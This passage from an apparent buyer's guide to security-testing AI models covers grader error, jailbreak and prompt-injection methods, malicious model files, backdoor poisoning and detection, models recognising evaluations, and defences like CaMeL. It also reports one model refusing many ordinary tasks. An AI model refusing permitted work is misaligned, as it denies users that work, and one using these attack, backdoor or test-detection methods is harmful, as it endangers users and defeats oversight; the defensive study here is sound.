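The ranking of attacks can also change as the number of tries grows. Feng and colleagues compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, and the one that did worse on a single try was ahead by the 15th try.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Suppose an automated grader flags 60 of 1,000 attempts as successes, a rate of 6%. The insurer has checked the grader against human judgements and knows that it catches 90% of real successes, which is its sensitivity, and wrongly flags 4% of failures. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that dates from 1978:

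true rate ≈ (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Suppose a grader reports a 6% success rate over 1,000 attempts, but it catches only 90% of real successes and wrongly flags 4% of failures. The true success rate is then (0.06 − 0.04)/(0.90 − 0.04), or about 2.3%. About 23 attempts succeeded and the grader caught 21 of them, but it also flagged 39 of the 977 failures, so almost two-thirds of the reported successes were false alarms.

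The corrected success rate is only as reliable as the estimates of the grader's error rates. If the insurer estimated those error rates from 100 real successes and 100 failures, the method that Lee and colleagues describe gives a 95% confidence interval from 0% to 6.4%. Checking 1,000 failures instead of 100 would narrow it to between 0.2% and 4.7%. When successes are this rare, it takes less work for a person to read all 60 flagged answers and a sample of the others.

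When the target is an agent, a program can confirm many successful attacks without a grader. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether agents stay within their permitted limits, uses a model as grader only where the program finds no violation. If the program confirms a forbidden action in 3% of runs and the grader flags 6% of the remaining runs, the total is 8.8% before correcting for the grader error rates above and 5.3% after. *ScopeBench* reports the program's count as a minimum and uses the corrected figure only to check how much the grader's errors affect the result.

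False alarms build up when the tester makes many tries per scenario and counts the scenario as broken after one flagged answer. With a 4% false-positive rate and independent errors, a model that gave 100 harmless answers in every scenario would still appear to fail in about 98% of them.

### How bad graders can be

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated graders with human labels on 6,642 answers from four open models under attack. One grader had flagged all of these answers as harmful, but people agreed on only 1,437. Four other graders did little better than guessing on a balanced selection of the answers. This sample makes graders look worse than they would in normal use, because it leaves out the obvious refusals that the first grader had not flagged.

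Having several graders vote did not solve the problem, because they were sometimes wrong even when nearly unanimous. In one comparison, Best-of-N, which scrambles letters and tries again, ranked as the most successful attack before correction and the least successful afterwards. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged answers for each goal instead of stopping at the first.

The choice of grader can reverse a conclusion. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* tested requests translated into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. A check for refusal phrases counted 96.0% of these attacks as successful, but a model that judged the content counted only 2.7%. The researchers read 50 of the answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

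Graders can also make equally safe models look different. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the grader judges about 80% of each system's answers correctly. But it counts more failed attacks as successes on one system and misses more successful attacks on the other, so the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using the same grader error rates for both models in a comparison. The insurer should check the grader separately on answers from each model it is considering.

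### Compliance and useful harm

A model can comply with a harmful request and still give a useless answer. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) points out that an answer can contain toxic language without fulfilling the request, and that a dangerous answer may be calm and neutral.

In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much jailbreaks reduce the quality of a model's answers. It's hard to grade instructions for a weapon, so they made models refuse questions with known answers, such as school mathematics, and then jailbroke the models. The "tax" is the share of the model's original accuracy lost. If a model normally gets 90% of the questions right but only 45% after a jailbreak, the tax is 50%. The tax was as high as 92% for PAIR, which keeps rewriting the request, but small for an attack that showed the model many examples of compliance.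 The experiments used Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the percentages may not hold for current models.

How much the quality of the model's answer matters depends on the harm. If a travel insurer's chatbot promises cover that the policy excludes, the promise is the harm, even if the rest of the answer is nonsense. But a company worried about staff using a model to write malware should check whether the code runs.

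The requests also have to be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a public set of 160 supposedly forbidden requests and found that one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Only one of the ten requests about political activities clearly broke OpenAI's policy. A buyer can learn little about a model's security from a high success rate on such a set.

### Telling two models apart

Suppose one model fails 5% of the time and another 8%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when the models are equal, a buyer needs

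*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.92) / 0.03²

or roughly 1,050 independent attempts on each model. With 300 attempts on each, the buyer can reliably detect only a much larger gap, such as 5% against 11%. If it happened to measure exactly 5% and 8%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from −1 to +7 percentage points, so the models might be equally secure.

Miller recommends testing both models on the same questions (here, attack scenarios) and analysing the difference on each one. Some scenarios are harder to defend than others for any model, and pairing the results removes that variation. If the two models' outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, pairing about halves the number of attempts needed. Repeating a few scenarios increases that number. Ten attempts per scenario, with the correlation assumed earlier, would multiply it by 5.5.

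### Attacks that nobody tried

The upper bound of 1% applies only to attacks like those in the test, not to better ones. If a search finds working attacks in 20% of scenarios, and a person has confirmed them, 20% is a minimum for what a stronger attacker could achieve in those scenarios. The real figure can be far above the minimum. Most of the defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* had reported attack success rates near zero before adaptive attacks broke them.

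A better attack can also change how quickly repeated tries succeed. In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026), the chance of a safe answer was close to 1 for most requests without an attack, but about 0.9 under the GCG attack. At 0.9, an attacker would need 22 independent tries for a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. A buyer who had tested only the plain requests could not have predicted this by running more tries and extrapolating.

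### Attacks the vendor has already seen

A clean result on public attacks may mean only that the vendor trained the model to resist those specific attacks. Outsiders can rarely prove this, because developers disclose so little about their training data. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this explanation, but CAISI's adaptive attacks may also have been stronger than the public ones.

PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that a NIST programme announced in July 2026 evaluates models on datasets that developers can't access. The programme covers AI performance in general, not just security.

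A buyer can check for the problem by writing new attacks with the same goals and techniques as the public ones. If none of 300 public attacks works but nine of 300 new ones do, the difference is unlikely to be chance, and the buyer should rely on the 3% success rate of the new attacks. It should also keep the new attacks private so it can reuse them.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when its input looks like a test. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal calculations, and found that models may recognise many existing test prompts as evaluations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that probes could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models it studied, with scores above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

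These results show that the models represent the difference internally, but not that they act on it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, separates whether a model recognises a test from whether it behaves more safely as a result. It argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead if they don't specify which of the two was measured.

A buyer with query-only access can't use probes, but it can make its tests look real. Customers called "Test User 14" and addresses ending in ".test" are clues that the agent is being tested. Inside an isolated network, the insurer can instead use realistic names, spelling mistakes, and ordinary-looking addresses on domains it owns. It can also run the same attacks in an artificial version and a realistic one. If the agent fails in 1% of the artificial runs and 6% of the realistic ones, the insurer should use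 the 6% figure, whatever the reason for the difference.

### Setting a pass mark

A pass mark is the highest failure rate the buyer will accept. The buyer should set it before testing, because after a disappointing result it is tempting to decide that 3% is good enough. One way to calculate it is

pass mark = acceptable yearly loss / (hostile inputs per year × average cost of a failure)

The table applies this to the claims assistant, with invented figures. The last column uses the rule of dividing by 3 in reverse.

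| Attacker's goal | Hostile emails per year | Cost of a failure | Acceptable yearly loss | Pass mark | Clean independent attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant a false note in a claim file | 400 | £500 | £2,000 | 1% | 300 |
| Steal another customer's record | 400 | £50,000 | £20,000 | 0.1% | 3,000 |

The insurer should compare the pass mark with the upper bound, not the observed rate. One success in 300 attempts is an observed rate of 0.3%, but the upper bound is about 1.6%, so the assistant would fail a 1% pass mark. For the assistant to pass with one success, the insurer would have to plan about 475 attempts from the start. It can't keep adding attempts until the result looks good, because that would make a lucky pass more likely than the 95% confidence level implies.

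The number of hostile emails is usually a guess, so the insurer should repeat the calculation with 40 and 4,000. At 4,000, the pass mark for stealing a record falls to 0.01%, and the test would need 30,000 attempts without a single successful attack. For a harm that serious, the insurer may not be able to afford a test that would justify giving the agent access.

A single rate also hides sudden changes. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) estimates risk from the number of attempts, their chance of success and the expected damage per success, then simulates what happens if someone releases a jailbreak that works on everything. The insurer can run a similar calculation. If planted notes succeed 0.5% of the time for 11 months, then 40% of the time for one month while a new attack circulates, the insurer should expect about 15 failures from 400 emails spread evenly over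 the year, instead of two. At £500 each, those failures would cost about £7,500, even though the assistant met the 1% pass mark for most of the year.

### Does a pass mark mean anything against an adaptive attacker?

Some of these problems support a more basic objection, which is that a success rate covers only the attempts the tester chose to make. A criminal searches for one attempt that works and sends it to everyone, rather than picking attempts at random from the same collection. Once the criminal has found an email that hijacks the assistant half the time, the relevant rate is 50%, even if the test measured 0.5%. On this view, whether a model passes depends as much on the tester's skill as on the model's security.

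The objection is right about systems that pass, because a result below the mark can't guarantee that an adaptive attacker's success rate will stay below it too. But after a confirmed failure, an attacker with similar skill and access could do what the tester did, so buyers can still use the mark to rule out bad systems.

Rankings are also useful, because a buyer choosing between two models needs to know only which is harder to attack. If equally skilled testers spend the same effort on each model and succeed far more often against one, the other is the better choice on security. The difference can be large. In Gray Swan's 2026 competition, the strongest model resisted all the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL.

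A ranking can still be wrong if the tester developed the attacks on only one of the models, or if the grader makes different mistakes on each. The buyer should adapt attacks to both models and compare their success rates after 1, 10 and 100 tries. If the same model comes out ahead each time, the buyer has good reason to prefer it, but it may still not be secure enough to connect to customer records.

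## What more can a buyer learn when it holds the model's files?

A buyer that downloads a model can examine the files before running them, attack the model with methods that need its weights, and search for hidden behaviour that ordinary questions would not reveal. However, the download can contain malware, a risk that customers of a hosted model avoid.

### Files that can run code

Suppose the travel insurer decides to run its claims assistant on an open-weight model from Hugging Face. The model's weights are numbers, but some of the file formats used to store weights can also hold instructions. The best known is pickle, which many PyTorch models use. It is a standard way of saving objects in the programming language Python. A pickle file lists the steps for rebuilding an object, and those steps can call other functions on the computer. Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* describes PyTorch files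 on Hugging Face that ran system commands as soon as someone loaded them.

The newer safetensors format stores only numbers and their descriptions, so loading it runs no code. But a model's page can also offer scripts, which can run any code. In May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found a page that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model that removes personal details from text. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) reports that the page copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and included a loading script that installed a program for stealing information. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, a count the attackers probably inflated to make the page look trustworthy.

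Attackers have also misused GGUF, a popular format for running language models on ordinary computers. *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (November 2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that a researcher examined 3.27 million public repositories and found five malicious ones, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. In one campaign, the attackers added a Windows program to the end of the model file, in a part that the software running the model doesn't read. They also edited the chat template, the text that turns a conversation into the model's input, so that every answer began with a command that would extract and start the program if a person ran it. Three other repositories contained hidden instructions for AI agents to download and run a script themselves, which would be more dangerous for a buyer whose agent can use a terminal.

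The insurer should therefore read the chat template and any scripts as carefully as it would read a stranger's software.

### What scanners catch and miss

Hugging Face scans uploaded files for malware. One of its scanners, Picklescan, checks for a list of dangerous functions. In early 2025, ReversingLabs found two malicious PyTorch models that Picklescan had not flagged, probably because the attackers had compressed them in an unusual format. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that simply changing a file's extension can also evade Picklescan. The researchers uploaded one malicious pickle file under several names. Picklescan flagged it when the name ended in ".pkl" or ".pt" but classed it as "not a pickle" when the name ended in ".json" or ".keras".

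A fake Qwen2 model stayed on Hugging Face for three days in March 2026 and was downloaded 108 times. The file gave an attacker remote control of the computer that loaded it. According to its finder's account, *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*, every scanner either reported no issue or had not finished. Checking the file size would have exposed the fake, because the file was only 10.2 kilobytes, while a real model with seven billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each.

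Newer scanners are better at detecting known attacks. *DITTO* (2026) presents one that caught all 92 malicious models in a test set that also contained 959 harmless ones. But the scanner's developers built that test set, and the scanner can still miss new attacks. The same paper reveals a weakness that earlier scanners missed. Pickle files can refer to functions by number, and an attacker can change which function a number refers to.

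No scanner catches every malicious file, so the insurer should first open a pickle file on an isolated computer that stores no passwords and has no network connection. It can convert the weights to safetensors there and copy only the converted file to its own systems.

### Signatures and provenance records

A digital signature lets a buyer check who released a file and whether anyone has changed it since. The developer runs each file through a hash function, which produces a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file changes. The developer then signs the list of fingerprints with a private key. The buyer recalculates the fingerprints and checks the signature with the developer's public key.

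The buyer must get that public key from a source it trusts, because an impostor can sign a fake model with its own key and post the matching public key beside the model. A fingerprint posted there has the same weakness, since whoever replaced the file could have replaced the fingerprint too.

A provenance record is a signed account of how the files were made, including the base model, the training data, the code and the company that ran the training. If researchers later find a backdoor in a base model, buyers can use these records to work out which products inherited it. Neither a signature nor a provenance record shows that the weights are harmless, because a developer may sign a model without knowing that its training data was poisoned.

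If a model has no signature, the insurer can still record the fingerprints of the files it tested and check that its live system runs the same files.

### Attacks guided by gradients

With the weights, a tester can calculate a gradient, which shows how much a small change to each part of the input would raise the score of a wrong answer. HopSkipJump needs many queries to estimate a direction like this. The weights give it exactly, in one calculation. A standard attack on an image classifier works as follows:

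1. Calculate the gradient for the current image.
2. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that favours the wrong label.
3. Pull back any pixel that has moved further than the size limit allows.
4. Repeat until the label changes or the budget runs out.

Text is harder to attack this way because a tester can't change a word by 1%. GCG instead uses the gradient to shortlist promising replacements at each position, then tests them and keeps the best.

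Gradient methods also find different weaknesses. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out that many query-only attacks on language models read like natural language, while gradient searches often produce strings that look like nonsense. A human tester would be very unlikely to type one by chance. Attackers can run the same search on their own copy of an open-weight model, so the insurer should include these attacks in its threat model.

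### Internal activations and further training

A tester can also read a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. With queries alone, the auditor can only collect answers and look for bias, but access to the activations lets the auditor train a probe to tell from them whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the probe fails, that suggests the model isn't using this information but doesn't prove it, because a better probe might have found it.

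The tester can also alter the model's activations directly to look for internal states that lead to bad behaviour. Some of those states may never arise from a real input, so a failure is only a warning. A buyer can be more confident in a model that resists these attacks than in one that has only resisted altered inputs.

A buyer that holds the weights can also test how easily further training removes the safeguards. The insurer could train copies of the model on 10, 100 and 1,000 examples of a model complying with harmful requests, then rerun its attacks on each. Casper and colleagues cite research suggesting that a few examples may be enough. Since outsiders can't retrain the insurer's own copy, this result matters mostly to companies that pass the weights on or let customers train the model.

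The insurer has more reason to worry about its own fine-tuning. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) suggests comparing a model's safety before and after fine-tuning. If the hijacking rate rises from 2% to 6% after the insurer trains the model on old claims, that training has weakened the model, which no evaluation of the original would have revealed.

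### Are queries enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that an audit based only on queries can't be rigorous. A language model accepts far too many possible inputs to try them all, so testers have to guess which ones matter. A finite number of queries can prove that a weakness exists but not that none does. Testers also can't separate the model's behaviour from the effects of its filters, and a developer that knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without repairing the underlying fault. They also criticise Google for telling the European Union in 2021, without evidence, that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than reading its source code.

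*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that query-only testing is the minimum any informative audit needs. Such testing produces concrete evidence about the actual system, works on any kind of model and is less likely to leak the vendor's secrets. Its results also show how the system behaves in practice, whereas someone must still work out what a finding about activations means for users. The paper accepts that some questions need deeper access but does not settle which ones.

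The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because an auditor and a buyer need different things. An auditor may have to judge a model for every possible use. The insurer mainly wants to know whether a hostile email can make its own assistant leak a record, and it can test this more directly by attacking the complete system than by studying the weights. Queries are a good way to find common failures but a poor way to find failures that almost no input triggers, such as backdoors, which are designed to be triggered rarely.

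### Why ordinary tests miss backdoors

Suppose an attacker has trained a model to misbehave when its input contains a particular sequence of three tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000³, or 125 trillion, such sequences. A random input of 100 tokens contains 98 sequences of three. If the insurer tries a million such inputs, its chance of hitting the trigger is about one in 1.3 million.

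Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that part of a trigger is often enough to set off a backdoor. If the first two tokens were enough here, the chance of triggering it with a million inputs would rise to about 4%.

Backdoor triggers made of ordinary words can fire by accident. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) studied agents with a backdoor that made them send data out through their tools. Triggers of two or three words worked on more than 96% of the queries that contained them and fired on fewer than 0.3% of ordinary queries. At 0.3%, 1,000 ordinary queries would set off the backdoor about three times, though a tester might notice this only in the tool calls. The backdoored models scored within 1% of the originals on a standard benchmark, so a general quality check would not have revealed the backdoor.

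### How few documents can plant one

Developers train language models on huge amounts of public text, so an attacker outside the company can plant a backdoor by publishing poisoned pages for them to collect. Researchers used to assume that the attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be impractical for a large model.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that assumption at UK AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger, then random gibberish. The documents were meant to make the model write gibberish whenever a prompt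 contained the trigger.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. The pattern also held when the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference, so a buyer can't count on a large fine-tuning set to dilute a few bad examples.

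The experiment doesn't show that 250 web pages could corrupt a current commercial model. The largest model tested was small by current standards. Writing gibberish is also a simple behaviour, and a backdoor that makes an agent steal files might need more examples. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether backdoors from initial training would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, more training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. But Microsoft cites earlier work by Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove planted backdoors, so the insurer shouldn't assume that its own fine-tuning would remove one.

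### Reconstructing the trigger

Microsoft's scanner tries to work out the trigger from the weights, without knowing what the backdoor does. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, and works as follows:

1. Give the model only the special markers that normally open a conversation, and collect the text it produces.
2. Pick out pieces of text that keep recurring.
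3. Put each piece into ordinary prompts and measure two effects. A trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt, and it makes the output much less random.
4. Rank the pieces by how strongly they show these effects.

As summarised in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models whose triggers produced a fixed output, and it flagged none of 13 clean ones. With so few clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. Even a 2% rate would be a problem if backdoors are rare. If one in 1,000 downloaded models has a backdoor, a buyer that scans 1,000 would get about 20 false alarms and probably one real detection.

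The first step can also fail. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried it on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about fictional series such as Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. Other triggers have no fixed wording to recover. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites backdoors whose trigger is split across a conversation, and others that activate when the buyer fine-tunes the model.

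A different kind of scanner looks for the attacker's chosen output. If a model has learned to produce one fixed sentence, the first word or two may be enough to make it finish the rest, whatever the prompt. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, gives BAIT, a scanner of this type, an average score of 0.98 at separating backdoored models from clean ones, compared with 0.61 for earlier methods and 0.5 for guessing. This approach would be less useful against a backdoor that makes the model write different insecure code each time.

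Another difficulty is that finding a string that causes harmful answers doesn't prove that anyone planted a backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) recovered triggers that were mostly gibberish and looked nothing like the planted ones, yet worked almost as well. But GCG can also find gibberish that jailbreaks a clean model.

If a buyer has both a fine-tuned model and the base model it came from, it can compare their weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a test that flagged every backdoored model but also two of six clean ones, which had been trained more slowly than the clean models used to set the threshold. A version of the test that corrected for the size of the weight changes flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoored model. A buyer rarely knows exactly how a vendor trained a model,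 so it should expect more false alarms than a paper reports for models that all had similar training.

### Detecting a backdoor as it fires

A model's activations can reveal a backdoor when the input contains the trigger. The tester records the activations for pairs of contrasting statements, finds the direction in which they differ, and measures how far each new input moves the activations in that direction. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that this kind of probe scored above 0.99 on deliberately backdoored models, even when the statements had nothing to do with the trigger. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), internal features separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly in two models whose triggers made them switch from English to French or German. Some of those features responded to the trigger but didn't control the switch, so turning them off might not have disabled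 the backdoor.

These methods work only on inputs that contain the trigger. The insurer therefore can't use them to clear a model before deployment, but it can run them while the assistant is in use to flag such inputs.

*SpecGuard* (2026) describes another alarm, which uses a small second model to predict what the main model will write, as many systems already do to save time. When a backdoor is triggered, the main model's output differs from the prediction. In the main experiments, the alarm missed at most 0.3% of triggered queries. False alarms came mostly from short answers, which give the small model few words to predict correctly. If the small model has the same backdoor, it predicts the bad answer and the alarm doesn't go off, so the buyer should get the two models from different sources.

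### Backdoors that testers can't find

All these scanners look for traces that an attacker might avoid leaving. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors are undetectable in practice if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold. In its example, a bank pays a dishonest company to train a loan classifier. The company then tells paying applicants how to guarantee approval with a tiny change to their application, such as altering the loan amount by a few pence.

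The first construction works on any classifier and can't be detected by testers who can only send queries. The company adds a check for a digital signature hidden in small details of the application. If the signature is valid, the classifier changes its answer. Only the company has the private key needed to produce a valid signature, so the bank would have to break the signature scheme to find even one application on which the altered classifier and the original give different answers.

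The second construction works even against testers who have the weights and the training data. The company follows the agreed training method but replaces the random numbers at the start with specially chosen ones that look random. To tell the resulting classifier from one trained with truly random numbers, the bank would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no computer can solve in a reasonable time. The bank might also test the classifier against adversarial examples and find it robust, even though some small change to each application would reverse the decision.

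Goldwasser and colleagues proved the second result only for two kinds of model, both much simpler than a modern language model. The result doesn't show that every backdoor is undetectable, or that any vendor has planted one of this kind. The attacker also has to control the training or the weights, and a stranger who publishes poisoned web pages controls neither.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) examines that weaker attacker. If a model can learn a rule for recognising triggers by training on labelled examples, a defender with the weights and as many examples can learn the same rule by repeating the training. In experiments on four language models, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked and resisted reconstruction. But the defender needs examples of the trigger, and a buyer that has just downloaded a normal-looking model has none.

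A buyer can reduce the risk of a backdoor without detecting one, though each method has limits. The buyer could supply the random numbers and demand a mathematical proof that the vendor followed the agreed procedure, but this works only when the vendor provides computing power and the buyer chooses the method. It could also add random noise to each input, as in randomised smoothing, to disrupt small hidden signals, but an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a larger signal. More training may not help, because the signature backdoor can survive it.

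### What queries alone can show

If the insurer keeps its hosted model, it can't run Microsoft's scanner or read the model's activations, but it can still test the model with ordinary emails. If 3,000 independent ones set off no hidden behaviour, the upper bound on the share of similar emails that would do so is about 0.1%. This bound covers only accidental triggering, because an attacker who knows the trigger will put it in every email.

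Some query-only methods do better than random inputs. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) fed each model's answer back to it as the next input, in the hope that the conversation would drift towards the trigger. Across six backdoored models, this method found triggers in 2.16% of rounds, compared with 0.83% when the researchers repeated the same prompt. It also raised two false alarms in 1,185 rounds on clean models. If rounds were independent, 100 of them would catch a backdoor about 89% of the time and raise a false alarm on a clean model about 16% of the time. These were open models with planted backdoors, so the detection rate may be much lower against an attacker who has tried to avoid this test.

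The insurer can also try triggers that an attacker would have a reason to choose, such as its own name, a competitor's name or a future date, and compare the results with those for similar harmless words. It can ask the vendor, which has the weights, whether and how it has scanned them. If none of this reveals a backdoor, the insurer can report how many inputs it tried, of what kinds, and that none of them set off a backdoor, but it can't report that the model has none.

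## What should a buyer do with the results, and when must it test again?

A buyer that finds a weakness in a purchased model usually can't retrain the model to remove it, but can decide whether to use the model, what to connect it to and what to check afterwards.

Suppose the travel insurer has finished testing its claims assistant. In 300 independent attempts at each goal, hidden instructions caused the assistant to plant a false note 12 times (4%) and open another customer's record twice (0.7%). Both rates exceed the insurer's limits for passing, which are 1% and 0.1% respectively.

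### Five choices

The insurer could reject the model. This makes sense if another model did clearly better in the same tests, or if the job can't be done without the permission that attackers exploit.

The buyer could narrow the assistant's use, for example by giving it only claims below £200. That would limit the loss from a false note, but it wouldn't prevent the theft of records, because an attacker can hide the same instruction in a small claim.

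The buyer could add protection around the model, such as a filter, human approval or a design that keeps hostile text away from the tools.

The insurer could accept the risk and record the decision. At 400 hostile emails a year and £500 per false note, a 4% rate would cost about £8,000 a year, four times what the insurer was willing to lose. The record should include the measured rate and its upper bound, the configuration, the expected loss, the manager who accepted the risk and the date the acceptance expires.

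Finally, the insurer could report the weakness privately to the vendor's security team and wait for a repair. A useful report includes the model version, the settings, the number of attempts and successes, and logs of one attack that the vendor can replay. Microsoft took about four months to repair EchoLeak fully, so the insurer should switch off the affected permission while it waits.

The vendor's repair may also be as narrow as those for Copilot and Agentforce. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) says that vendors usually fix such leaks by blocking the route the data took out, so the insurer should test other routes before it restores the permission.

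### Removing one ingredient

Removing any one part of Willison's "lethal trifecta" (hostile text, private data and a way to send data out) stops data from leaking, even if the model obeys every hidden instruction it reads. The third part is the easiest to overlook. Even showing the user a link to click can let data out, according to Willison.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these three properties:

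- it processes untrustworthy inputs
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three shouldn't act without supervision, such as a person approving its actions. The third property is broader than Willison's, so the rule also covers an agent that deletes files or makes payments without leaking anything.

Meta applies the rule to an imaginary email assistant. Its developer could let it read only messages from trusted senders, keep it away from sensitive data, or have a person check any draft addressed to an untrusted recipient. An insurer can't limit the assistant to trusted senders, because claims come from strangers. It also can't keep the assistant away from all sensitive data, because the assistant needs the claimant's record. But it can limit where the assistant sends email.

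The rule is designed for the most serious consequences of an injection. Meta says it doesn't cover lesser ones, such as false information in the agent's answer. A false note is one of these lesser failures but could still cost the insurer £500, so the note needs separate protection.

### Separating instructions from data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, lets an agent work with hostile text without letting that text choose the agent's actions. It uses two models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works, and for the claims assistant the steps would be as follows:

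1. The first model sees the insurer's instructions and descriptions of the tools, but not the email. It writes a short program: fetch the claimant's record, extract the details of the claim, write a note and send a reply.
2. The second model reads the email and extracts the details. It has no tools.
3. Ordinary software runs the program, keeps track of where each piece of data came from, and checks the insurer's rules before every use of a tool.

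If an invoice contains an instruction to email the customer database to a stranger, the second model may read the instruction but can't act on it, and the program has no step that sends the database. But the invoice can still make the second model extract £4,000 instead of £400, and the program would then put the wrong figure in the note. A rule about recipients wouldn't catch this, because the note goes to the right recipient.

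Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on systems in which one agent delegates work to others. Protecting each agent on its own left the system open to attack. In one demonstration, a database of job applicants contained a hidden instruction. The coordinating agent included a summary of the database in its request to a messaging agent, which trusted the whole request and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. An extended version, multi-CaMeL, prevents this by passing instructions and data between agents separately.

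The table shows results for multi-CaMeL on an adapted version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacks per model and 97 ordinary tasks without attacks.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded, without → with | Ordinary tasks completed, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% → 0.0% | 86.6% → 66.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% → 0.0% | 69.1% → 52.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% → 0.0% | 78.4% → 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% → 0.0% | 76.3% → 26.8% |

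Across the five models tested, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without protection and 0.2% with ordinary CaMeL in each agent. The agents completed far fewer tasks with CaMeL, especially with the older models. Fable 5 refused 52 of the ordinary tasks, perhaps because it detected a security test. On the other 45, its completion rate fell only from 91.1% to 84.4%.

These losses in task performance are larger than some descriptions of CaMeL suggest. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says that the original version kept task performance "comparable" on AgentDojo. Part of the difference may come from the multi-agent setting. Most of the failures Peters-Gill and colleagues saw happened because the first model had to commit to a plan before seeing any data, and the data then required a step it hadn't planned. Routine claims follow much the same steps each time, so the insurer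 might lose less performance, but it would have to measure this with its own 100 ordinary claims.

The test used a fixed set of attacks, so GPT-5.5's 0% attack success rate without protection doesn't show that it would resist an attacker who adapts. CaMeL's design is stronger evidence for it than these percentages are, but the design depends on correct software. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that the tracking software can sometimes label a value as trusted when hostile data influenced it. One of them helped to create CaMeL and works for an AI security company.

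A buyer can use CaMeL only if it builds the agent itself or the vendor has built CaMeL in. An employee who connects several ready-made tools to an assistant doesn't get CaMeL's protection.

### Filters, approval and logging

Filters are the easiest protection to add because they don't change the agent's design. They fail when an attacker finds wording that the filter accepts, as Aim Labs did in EchoLeak and as adaptive attacks did against PIGuard. Willison notes that vendors often claim to catch 95% of attacks, which he calls "very much a failing grade" in web security. An attacker who can send many differently worded emails will probably get one past such a filter. A filter is still useful against crude attacks, as long as the insurer doesn't rely on it to protect a permission that could be removed instead.

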